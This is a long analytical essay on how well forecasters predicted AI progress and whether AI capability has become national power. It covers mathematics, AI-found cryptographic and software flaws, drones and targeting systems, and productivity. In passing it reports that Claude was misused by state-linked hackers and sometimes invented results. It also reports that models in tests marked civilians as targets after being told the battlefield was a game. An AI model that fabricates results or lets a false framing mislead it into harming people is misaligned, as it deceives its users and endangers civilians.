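LEAP's experts clearly underestimated progress on FrontierMath. Only 23 per cent of them expected a score of 90 per cent or more by 2030, and AI reached that score in 2026. Todd blames his low forecast partly on thinking in percentage points. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent looks tiny, but if scores are doubling, the next steps are 8, 16 and 32 per cent. He also wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

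The programming result is less reliable. Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53 per cent, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports 33 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Both figures are well above the experts' forecast of 14 per cent. But the set contained only 15 problems, according to a note at the end of the institute's post, so GPT-5.2 gave five correct answers where the experts had in effect predicted two.

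The time horizon is a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that METR times people on a large set of tasks, then gives the same tasks to models. A model's 80 per cent horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds four times in five. A three-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for three hours, or that it could do every job that takes a person that long.

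Todd writes that most people expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached this in April. This is right for the public but slightly wrong for experts and superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR published on 8 May for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was still just below both groups' medians. One more doubling would take it past every forecast in the table, including Todd's. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. They put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That figure is not directly comparable with the forecasts, because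 it is for success half the time and they are for success four times in five.

The share of work is the weakest of the five. LEAP's panellists had seen a starting figure of 2 per cent for late 2024, so those who said 4 per cent were predicting that the share would double. The economists who produced the starting figure later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1 per cent. If the 5.7 per cent is on the revised basis, the share grew by about 40 per cent, and forecasters had expected too much growth from a starting point that was too low.

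Revenue is the strongest example of forecasters underestimating AI, because customers' spending is harder to dismiss than a test score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but they were earning $30.4 billion. Many had assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, whereas it grew nearly fivefold.

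Todd also says that superforecasters underestimated progress most, but that isn't true of time horizons, where their median forecast was slightly higher than the experts'. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected.

### Mathematics, the largest miss

In December 2024 more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey about future milestones. By Todd's account, their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. The examples included the Millennium Prize problems, which are seven questions the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. People had solved one of them. LEAP's experts were more optimistic the next year, giving a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd put the chance at 7 per cent by December 2027.

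Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, though in October nobody had yet formally validated the result. Another, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, now has a computer-checked proof. The newsletter Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That result alone means the researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late.

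In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict progress like this. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". He was wrong, and his dismissal was more definite than his concerns about neural networks, which are often too vague to be proved wrong.

AI systems have had successes in mathematics beyond the famous proofs. henry (2026) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier that no model had solved. In October First Proof (2026), a project run with mathematicians, gave five AI systems ten research problems, with 24 hours for each system and no human help. Thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine at a cost of $1,888. GPT-6 Astra, the model it is built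 on, solved seven by itself for $36. Their write-ups were weaker than their mathematics, as the experts found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and gave a third of ProofCouncil's answers negative marks for exposition. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, solved none of the problems.

Epoch AI has since started testing models on unsolved problems. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. The gap between exam problems with known answers and original results turned out to be narrow, though Todd had expected it to be wide.

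Mathematics suits AI better than most work does because a computer can often check an answer, and developers can use those checks to train models by trial and error. Progress elsewhere has been less even. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model scored a record 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but 164 for software, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. The missed forecast counts heavily against people who expected AI's abilities to take decades to arrive, but only slightly against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect decades between an ability and its effects.

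### Promises that came late or not at all

Enthusiasts have been making the opposite mistake for much longer. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1970 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said in 2015 that his team was committed to ensuring his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence at 16.

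The archive lists only failed forecasts and those still open, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. Some of its verdicts also mix up capability and employment. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The archive's evidence against him is that America now has more radiologists. This shows that his advice was bad, but not whether deep learning reads scans better than radiologists do.

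Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026) is a more ambitious Chinese count, covering 239 public forecasts and promises with a definite target year, made by scientists, companies and governments.

| Result | Number | Share of those with a result |
|---|---|---|
| Kept on time | 13 | 10% |
| Kept late | 5 | 4% |
| Partly kept | 17 | 14% |
| Not kept so far | 89 | 72% |
| Total with a result | 124 | 100% |

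The often-quoted 10 per cent is therefore a share of 124 promises, although the article's summary applies it to all 239. The deadlines for the other 115 have presumably not yet passed. Promises fulfilled late took 1.8 to 3.7 times as long as promised. The article's rule of thumb, based on these delays, is that "three years" in AI tends to mean ten or more.

The sample is lopsided. Elon Musk made 78 of the promises and kept five on time. Most of his promises were about self-driving cars, robotaxis and humanoid robots, so many are probably the same promise with a later date, each counted as a separate failure. Even if all 78 had fallen due, everyone else would have kept 8 out of 46 on time, or 17 per cent. Self-driving accounts for 95 of the 239 promises, and only six of those came true. Bold promises are also easier to find than modest ones, because journalists report them and critics remember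 them. Correcting for these biases would not plausibly make the record good.

The count is still compatible with Todd's finding that the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, because Todd measures how late a prediction came true, while the count records only whether it met its deadline. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which also grades forecasts pass or fail, marks only one of five settled forecasts as a success, an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. One of the four failures is Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025. Some companies were writing very little code by hand a year later, so by Todd's method the forecast was fairly good.

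The two methods also give roughly similar estimates of how late things are. Todd advises assuming that what company heads promise within six months will take six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. That is close to the 1.8 to 3.7 times in the Chinese count. Taking three times as long would make a six-month promise one year late and a ten-year promise 20 years late.

They also cover different things. Todd's 18 months were a very good period for language models, whereas the count includes seventy years of research and many forecasts about self-driving cars. Software can improve with every release, but a robotaxi has to be safe on a particular city's streets and get permission to drive there. Todd is somewhat generous to company heads, though. The ledger's failures also include Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, which missed by a wide margin.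 A defence ministry could reasonably accept a laboratory's date for a better coding model with a year added, and be much more sceptical about a date for an autonomous truck.

### What Todd's tally leaves out

Todd has a stake in the result. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. A finding that the supposed hype was too cautious vindicates him. But he reports his own errors, including the 7 per cent and a revenue forecast that may prove much too high, and most of his figures agree with other sources.

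The choice of questions matters more. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's horizons all measure mathematics or programming, where answers are easy to check, so they are closer to one test of forecasters than to three. METR's November update also covered work that needs judgement, and the results were much poorer. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. If Todd's list had included a forecast about either task, the enthusiasts might well have been the ones who were wrong.

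Scoring in October also biases the tally. The best score so far can only rise, so a forecast for December can already have proved too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year is over. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion, for example, still counts as within his range and will become a miss only if sales fail to catch up.

Epoch AI avoided this problem with its survey by waiting until the end of 2025. The AI Digest, which ran the survey, found most of the 421 participants through X and its own newsletter. The participants were unusually bullish, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

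| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $16bn a year | $30.4bn a year |
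| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

"Almost everyone" is too strong, since these forecasters were nearly exact on FrontierMath and overestimated AI's performance on one programming test. Their benchmark forecasts were more accurate than their forecasts of real-world outcomes, some of which were too high and others too low.

More conventional forecasters have a longer history of underestimating benchmark scores. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that models' actual scores fell in the far upper tail of the first set of forecasts it followed. The Forecasting Research Institute found the same bias on three older benchmarks in 2025.

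Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. People who regard AI as a normal technology expected the same, so the outcome doesn't show which view is right. It is evidence only against those who predicted mass unemployment or explosive growth by 2026.

LEAP's panellists have changed their minds about AI's importance less than one might expect from the benchmark results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them twice to place AI in 2040 on a ten-point scale of technologies, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. They may be slow to revise their views, or they may think that a machine can do very hard mathematics and still change society only about as fast as electricity did.

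### How *AI 2027* has scored

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known attempt to describe the strong claim about AI month by month. In it, AI takes over AI research, capabilities surge, and the United States and China race each other. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the same group, estimates that events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. At 75 per cent, a development expected after 24 months would take 32. This is remarkably close for a scenario that most people thought wild when it appeared.

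The group also gave itself this score, after dropping some older predictions and leaving out others for lack of data. The average does not show that there were errors in both directions. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Its biggest numerical error was to expect much more public concern about AI than surveys have found.

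The prediction most relevant to the power of states has failed so far. In a chapter called "China Wakes Up", the scenario had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and giving them priority for computing power by mid-2026. The group thinks it would have heard if this had happened. Its forecast of the technical gap was nearly right. It predicted six months and now measures about four, though it suspects the true gap is wider.

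The group also found that AI was speeding up AI research less than in the scenario. More recent evidence suggests the opposite. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main estimate as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the increase probably due to AI itself. He thinks this means reality is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways.

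A six-month lead would be worth one year of ordinary progress if progress were twice as fast, and five years if it were ten times as fast. The strong claim depends on the size of this speed-up. METR's figure is the best available estimate of it, and for now it is much closer to a factor of one, meaning no speed-up, than to a factor of ten.

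## Whether AI capability has yet become national power

Most forecasters underestimated how capable AI would be by now. But a capability adds to a state's power only when the state's spies, soldiers or firms use it, and it improves the state's rank only while rivals lack it. The clearest recent evidence comes from security, where a single discovery can have an immediate effect. The evidence from war is patchier, and economists still disagree about what their statistics show.

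### Weaknesses in the internet's codes

Banks, browsers and embassies protect their messages with public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to undo. Nobody has proved that they can't be undone quickly. Cryptographers trust a method because many clever people have tried and failed to break it, so a machine that is very good at mathematics is a new kind of threat.

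On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had each discovered flaws in some of the encryption methods that internet traffic relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they have existed for as long as the encryption methods have. The companies told the American government, but they named no algorithms and are keeping their own methods secret. They also plan to replace the cryptography in their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Because this is expensive, it suggests that they believe what they announced.

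The findings do not affect the new post-quantum standards, the methods that the American standards agency NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers. The Financial Times, relying on two unnamed people, reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048, which is widely used in online finance (bloomingbit, *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, 2026). Several outsiders have guessed which methods are weak, but NIST's own statement named none (Soghoian, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, 2026).

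Some early reports mixed up two discoveries. On 30 November Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the government's warning to that paper. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who said the two were "not in the same ballpark". The secret discovery concerns algorithms now in use, and Whitehouse called it new and valid. His testimony is the most useful so far because the NCSC sells no AI, although it learned of the discovery from its American partner.

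On 2 December the NSA, the American agency that both makes and breaks codes, said in a statement with two other agencies that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA the same day told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. Both statements can be right if the attack is still impractical or very costly, because large networks take years to change. Washington had already moved its deadline for federal systems from 2035 to 2030. The NCSC called for urgent action but kept its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems must change by the end of 2030. About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to Whitehouse.

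The hurry makes sense because adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later, according to an NSA warning reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026). Replacing the cryptography cannot protect messages that a rival has already copied. Under a rule proposed by the cryptographer Michele Mosca, some messages will leak if the years they must stay secret plus the years needed to replace the cryptography exceed the years until an attack becomes practical. An embassy that needs 20 years of secrecy and four years to change its systems therefore already has a problem if an attack is 23 years away.

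Whitehouse does not expect criminals to exploit the discovery, which he thinks will remain "the domain of national security". If he is right, it favours the few states with large archives of intercepted messages and the computers to work through them. The United States probably had the most to gain by saying nothing. Instead it warned every government, including hostile ones, to switch to methods that the discovery doesn't affect. It may be reading other people's messages in the meantime without outsiders knowing.

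Soghoian asks whether the NSA had already found the weaknesses on its own. The agency says it employs more mathematicians than anyone else in the country, and it closely guards its successes. If it had found them, AI gave private companies knowledge the state already had, and the warning deprived the United States of an old advantage rather than a new one. There is no public evidence either way.

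Any lead is likely to be short. Two companies made their findings separately and within months of each other, so neither can have depended on rare luck. They also note in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". The AI Futures Project estimates that the best Chinese models are about four months behind, and a rival that knows a weakness exists has good reason to look for it.

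The work required original mathematics, but the results could be checked, and AI is strongest at that kind of mathematics. The damage would be the same whether or not the models understood what they had found.

### Flaws in software, and the rush to repair them

Most hackers exploit mistakes in ordinary software, which is easier than attacking the mathematics of encryption. In July Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited such mistakes by itself. OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and at first it limited the strongest abilities to trusted testers, according to *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (Axios, 2026). *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* (Linford, 2026), a news digest, reports that a security company's AI found a critical flaw in the programming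 language Java that people had missed for 12 years.

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Many of these companies sell AI or protection against it, so they stood to gain from alarm. But governments have given similar warnings. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a June statement by the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries: "The timeline is not years, it is months". Britain's NCSC gave a less precise timeline in November, when its *Cyber chief* predicted AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

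In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented results. The case counts against the view that a lead in AI belongs to the country that builds the model, because the attackers used Claude through accounts and did not have to copy or steal it.

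The effect on defenders is easier to document. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to repair flaws that Mythos had exposed. In November, a series of failures hit American banks, airlines, Microsoft's email and the NSA's internal network. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Forlini that badly installed repairs were linked to the failures at the NSA and the banks.

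That explanation is better supported for some of the failures than for others. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) treats it as settled, relying largely on a Washington Sun report. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) rates the Sun's claim misleading, because it rested on three anonymous sources and because the NSA, JPMorgan and the aviation regulator had explained their failures differently. Six days later, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said on the record that AI-related security repairs had caused recent banking glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). The explanation is therefore strongest for Bank of America, disputed for the NSA and JPMorgan, and weakest for the grounding of American flights, after which the regulator stopped installing new routers.

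If each repair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something important, a bank that installs 50 a month has about a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure that month. A bank that installs 1,000 has about a 63 per cent chance, even though each repair is no riskier. The usual remedy is to test each repair more carefully, which takes people and time. Jeff Collins, who runs a technology company, told Forlini that AI now finds flaws at machine speed while testing and deployment "remain stuck at human speed".

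This is the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and here it makes a country less safe because it doesn't slow attackers. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance expects the number of repairs to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. If he is right, the danger is greatest in the next few years, mainly for countries with a lot of old, connected software.

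The United States is one of those countries, even though its companies built the models. It also gets to use them first, so the net effect could raise or lower its rank. Rivals can learn from published repairs, which show attackers where the flaws were. The NSA's joint statement calls the widespread use of such AI by criminals and adversaries "inevitable". Finding flaws also bears on whether models are intelligent, because it requires them to search for a long time without losing track, which they could hardly do two years ago.

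### Drones and target lists

In Ukraine both armies use thousands of small drones that pilots steer by onboard video. Jamming often cuts the signal in the last few hundred metres. RAND argued in 2025 that the logical response was to let drones recognise their targets and finish the attack alone, and Ukraine was already doing so. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that software which locks on to a target had raised the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the number of drones needed for each hit falls from nearly seven to fewer than one and a half. The hit rates come from the Ukrainian side and probably describe good conditions.

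RAND also said that artillery remained far deadlier than drones. This was doubtful even then. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. The two claims don't quite contradict each other, because the estimate covers equipment, not casualties. But drones changed the war a good deal more than AI did. Human pilots flew most of these drones all the way to the target, and between 60 and 80 per cent of Ukraine's failed to reach it.

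Russia copied the idea quickly. Ukraine's military intelligence said in June 2025 that it had examined a Russian drone, the V2U, that could choose its own targets. The drone contained a small Chinese-made computer with an Nvidia module of a type sold for robots. American controls on large data-centre chips do little to prevent such drones, because recognising a tank takes far less computing power than training a frontier model.

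AI has also sped up target selection. The Pentagon's Project Maven now combines many kinds of intelligence on one map. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that about 20 soldiers using Maven had matched the roughly 2,000 targeting staff used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March 2026 The Washington Post reported that Maven, which by then included Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets for the American campaign against Iran.

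In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing intelligence officers it had interviewed, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, although they knew that about 10 per cent of the names were wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli army disputed the account, saying that analysts used the system only to cross-check intelligence and had to verify each target.

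These systems let an army strike more targets with fewer staff. It is much harder to tell whether they changed who won. The United States and Israel already had overwhelming superiority in the air, so neither campaign shows what AI would add against an equal. In Ukraine, where the sides are closer, two armies with similar software have mostly made movement more dangerous for both. RAND's observation that land war still depends on an army's ability to absorb terrible losses has held up better than its remark about artillery.

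RAND's main argument is about the people who use such systems. A machine that sorts intelligence for a commander may be worse than useless if it misses something important and makes the commander confident. RAND's example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the most advanced combat system of its day, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but the ship fired after members of the crew reported that it was descending as if to attack.

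Today's models can also be misled. Linford describes tests by the evaluation company Vals in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek marked civilians as targets after testers told them the battlefield was a game. The tests covered only the models, and a military system may have further checks. Still, an officer in a hurry could mislead a model by accident by describing a situation badly.

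The argument is persuasive for advice to commanders but less so for drones, since an army that loses one cheap drone in four to a software error can send another. Unreliability also limits a state's power only as far as the state minds the errors. An army that accepts a target list with one wrong name in ten still gains speed, though other people are harmed by the mistakes.

None of these uses needed general intelligence. Recognising a vehicle in a video takes only the kind of narrow AI that Horowitz wrote about in 2018. RAND thinks a middle power is unlikely to use AI to leap into the top rank, because computing power and talent are concentrated in the United States and China. So far, none has. Ukraine has instead used cheap machines to hold off a much larger neighbour, a smaller but not trivial achievement. RAND also warns that AI could strengthen non-state armed groups.

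### Productivity, firms and jobs

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known sceptical estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which calculated that AI would make the economy as a whole 0.66 per cent more productive after a decade. By his estimate, AI could affect about 20 per cent of work, measured by its value, and firms would find it worth using for about 23 per cent of that within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all work. He multiplied that share by a cost saving of about 14.4 per cent. Acemoglu thought the true figure was probably lower, because AI would do the easiest tasks first.

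Nobody objects to the multiplication itself, at least when the numbers are small. The dispute is about what to put into it.

| Share of work affected | Saving on that work | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 30% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |

A gain of 0.7 per cent over ten years would hardly affect any country's rank, even if one country got all of it, but a gain of 25 per cent would matter greatly if some countries gained much more than others. The method also leaves out new products and faster research, which are most of what enthusiasts expect.

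Acemoglu's estimate of how much work firms would automate in ten years already looks low. By one measure, AI assisted a larger share, 5.7 per cent, at the end of 2025. Assisting work isn't the same as automating it, so this doesn't refute the estimate, but it shifts the argument to how much AI saves when people use it.

METR ran the best-known experiment on that question in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but it made them 19 per cent slower. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent of their time. This is perhaps the more important finding, because most surveys of AI's benefits ask people how much time they saved.

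The result applied to experts working on familiar code with the models of early 2025, and it has not lasted. In February 2026 METR published early results from a second experiment. Programmers from the first experiment now finished about 18 per cent sooner with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent sooner. Both estimates were uncertain enough to include no effect. METR thought they were probably too low, because many programmers had refused to submit tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The experiment was becoming impossible to run because the people who gained most from AI would no longer work without it. Critics who still cite the 19 per cent figure as a fact about AI in general are relying on a measurement of tools that hardly anyone uses now.

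Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend heavily on the question asked. The US Census Bureau's survey showed about 10 per cent of American firms using AI in the autumn of 2025 and about 18 per cent a few months later. Much of the rise came when the Bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function. In February 2026 a group of economists published a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that about 70 per cent of firms used AI, and that more than 80 per cent of them reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

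National statistics are no clearer. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in early 2026 that American productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly twice its average for the past decade, and that the benefits of AI were starting to show. According to Constantin, the AI100 panel could find no such effect in macroeconomic data. Other factors, such as a recovery in investment or a revision to the number of jobs, can also raise a single year's figure, so Brynjolfsson's is compatible with AI having had a large effect or none.

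Young workers may be the exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. But Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

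The Canadian result suggests that a weak job market, rather than AI, explains some of the decline. The American and French studies compare jobs exposed to AI with other jobs, so a general slump doesn't easily explain their results. Even if AI is the cause, having fewer jobs for beginners changes who gets paid and need not make a country stronger. It could make the country weaker later if nobody has trained the next generation of experts.

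So far the country that builds the best models has not had the highest rate of AI use. Microsoft estimated that 64 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61 per cent in Singapore used AI in the second half of 2025, against 28 per cent in the United States, which ranked 24th. Ding warns about this kind of gap, although using a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganising a factory. The United States still has most of the profits, the data centres and the power to cut other countries off.

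Rivals can copy the use of AI in business by buying it or running open models. The AI100 panel expects the next advances to rely more on better algorithms and smaller models, because data and computing power are running short. That would help countries with fewer chips. Linford mentions Anthropic's report that Mythos adapted a model to AMD's chips in about three days, a job that had taken up to a year. Customers stay with Nvidia partly because such work is difficult, so a Chinese model that could do the same would help Chinese firms manage without American chips.

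### Which results fit which position

Here is how the main results fit the positions.

| Result | Strong claim | Ordinary technology | Bubble | Not really intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds weaknesses in cryptography | Fits | Fits | No bearing | Counts against the version about shortcuts |
| Repairs lag behind AI's discoveries | Fits | Fits well | No bearing | No bearing |
| Both sides in Ukraine use drones that find targets | Counts against a lasting lead | Fits | No bearing | Fits |
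| Little or no visible effect on productivity | Fits only if the effect comes later | Fits well | Fits | Fits |
| Fewer young people in exposed jobs | Fits | Awkward if AI is the cause | Counts against it mildly | Counts against it mildly |

Sceptics cite the missing productivity boom more than any other result, but it is the least useful for deciding between the positions. Narayanan and Kapoor expected it because firms reorganise slowly. Investors who fear a bubble expected it because they doubt the profits will come. People who think AI lacks judgement expected it because most office work has no quick check of success. Aschenbrenner did not expect ordinary firms to change much before AI had taken over AI research, so the lack of a boom in 2026 is little evidence against his view either.

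The cryptography findings are better evidence for choosing between the positions. They are very hard to reconcile with the idea that AI only repeats what it has read, and they reached intelligence agencies without any firm first having to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor's concession about attackers covers this, but it was an exception to their account, and that exception now includes one of the most important things AI has done. The findings only partly support the strong claim. A discovery of real military value came out of American laboratories, but within months the government had judged that the safest course was to tell everyone to replace the vulnerable cryptography.

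## How to judge the dispute fairly

Much of the evidence fits several positions, so people can read it as support for whatever they already believed. A fair judgement needs rules that both sides accept before the evidence arrives. They should first agree which proposition is in dispute: what machines can do, whether they are intelligent, what the companies are worth, or which states gain. Each side should then write down what would count for and against its own claims, how probable it thinks they are, when they will be judged, and by whom. Both sides should also keep a record of who conceded what.

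### Why the standard has to come first

In 2005 the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen published three experiments on hiring. In the first, each participant assessed one applicant for the job of police chief. The applicant was called either Michael or Michelle, and was either streetwise with little formal education or well educated with little street experience. Participants judged a qualification more important for a police chief when the man had it, though they did not think Michael had better qualifications than a Michelle with the same record. In the second experiment, which concerned a professor of women's studies, the criteria shifted in favour of the woman.

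In the third experiment, some participants had to say how much each qualification mattered before they learned the applicant's sex. That removed the discrimination, which suggests that the shifting criteria had caused it.

An invented example shows how little dishonesty this takes. One candidate scores 9 for education and 4 for street experience, and the other scores 4 and 9. If education counts for 60 per cent of the total, the first candidate wins by 7 to 6. If it counts for 40 per cent, the second wins by the same margin. Both weightings are defensible, so anyone who chooses the weights after meeting the candidates can choose the winner. In the same way, when a machine that excels at checkable problems is compared with a person who is better at open-ended work, the weights determine which is judged more intelligent.

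The result only partly carries over to AI. The participants were judging imaginary applicants and had no reputation to defend, and student experiments of that period often gave weaker results when other researchers repeated them. Participants could also set their criteria without knowing whom they would help, whereas everyone in the AI dispute already knows what today's models do well. The nearest equivalent is to set criteria for results nobody has seen, such as next year's models or an exam that hasn't been written yet. Committing to a standard also doesn't make it a good one. Committing to chess in 1979 would have stopped anyone from changing the test, but it would not have made chess a better test of general intelligence.

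### Dates, judges and probabilities

Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences* gives a good example of a question that people can settle. By the end of March 2027, will AI agents succeed at least half the time on software tasks that take people eight hours or more, according to METR or another public evaluation? Khoja's side put the chance at 90 per cent. METR's November results, with horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks, suggest that the answer is already yes.

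Economic questions are harder to word. In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Arnold Kling discusses a sceptic's offer to bet that AI will not have transformed the economy by February 2029. One condition was that no occupational category in the American statistics would lose half its jobs. Kling pointed out that the sceptic could lose the whole bet if one tiny category fell from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. The sceptic also had to be right on every condition. If there were ten independent conditions, each 95 per cent likely to hold, the chance of all ten holding would be about 60 per cent. Kling also gave the sceptic a 60 per cent chance of winning.

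Whoever writes a standard may profit from the verdict, so *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recommends asking who wrote it, who certifies the result and who may revise it. A company's definition of AGI makes a poorer public standard if the company gains from it, though that doesn't make the definition false. The paper also warns about choices hidden in a standard's wording. "Better than the average human", for example, leaves open which humans, at which tasks, and with how much time and effort.

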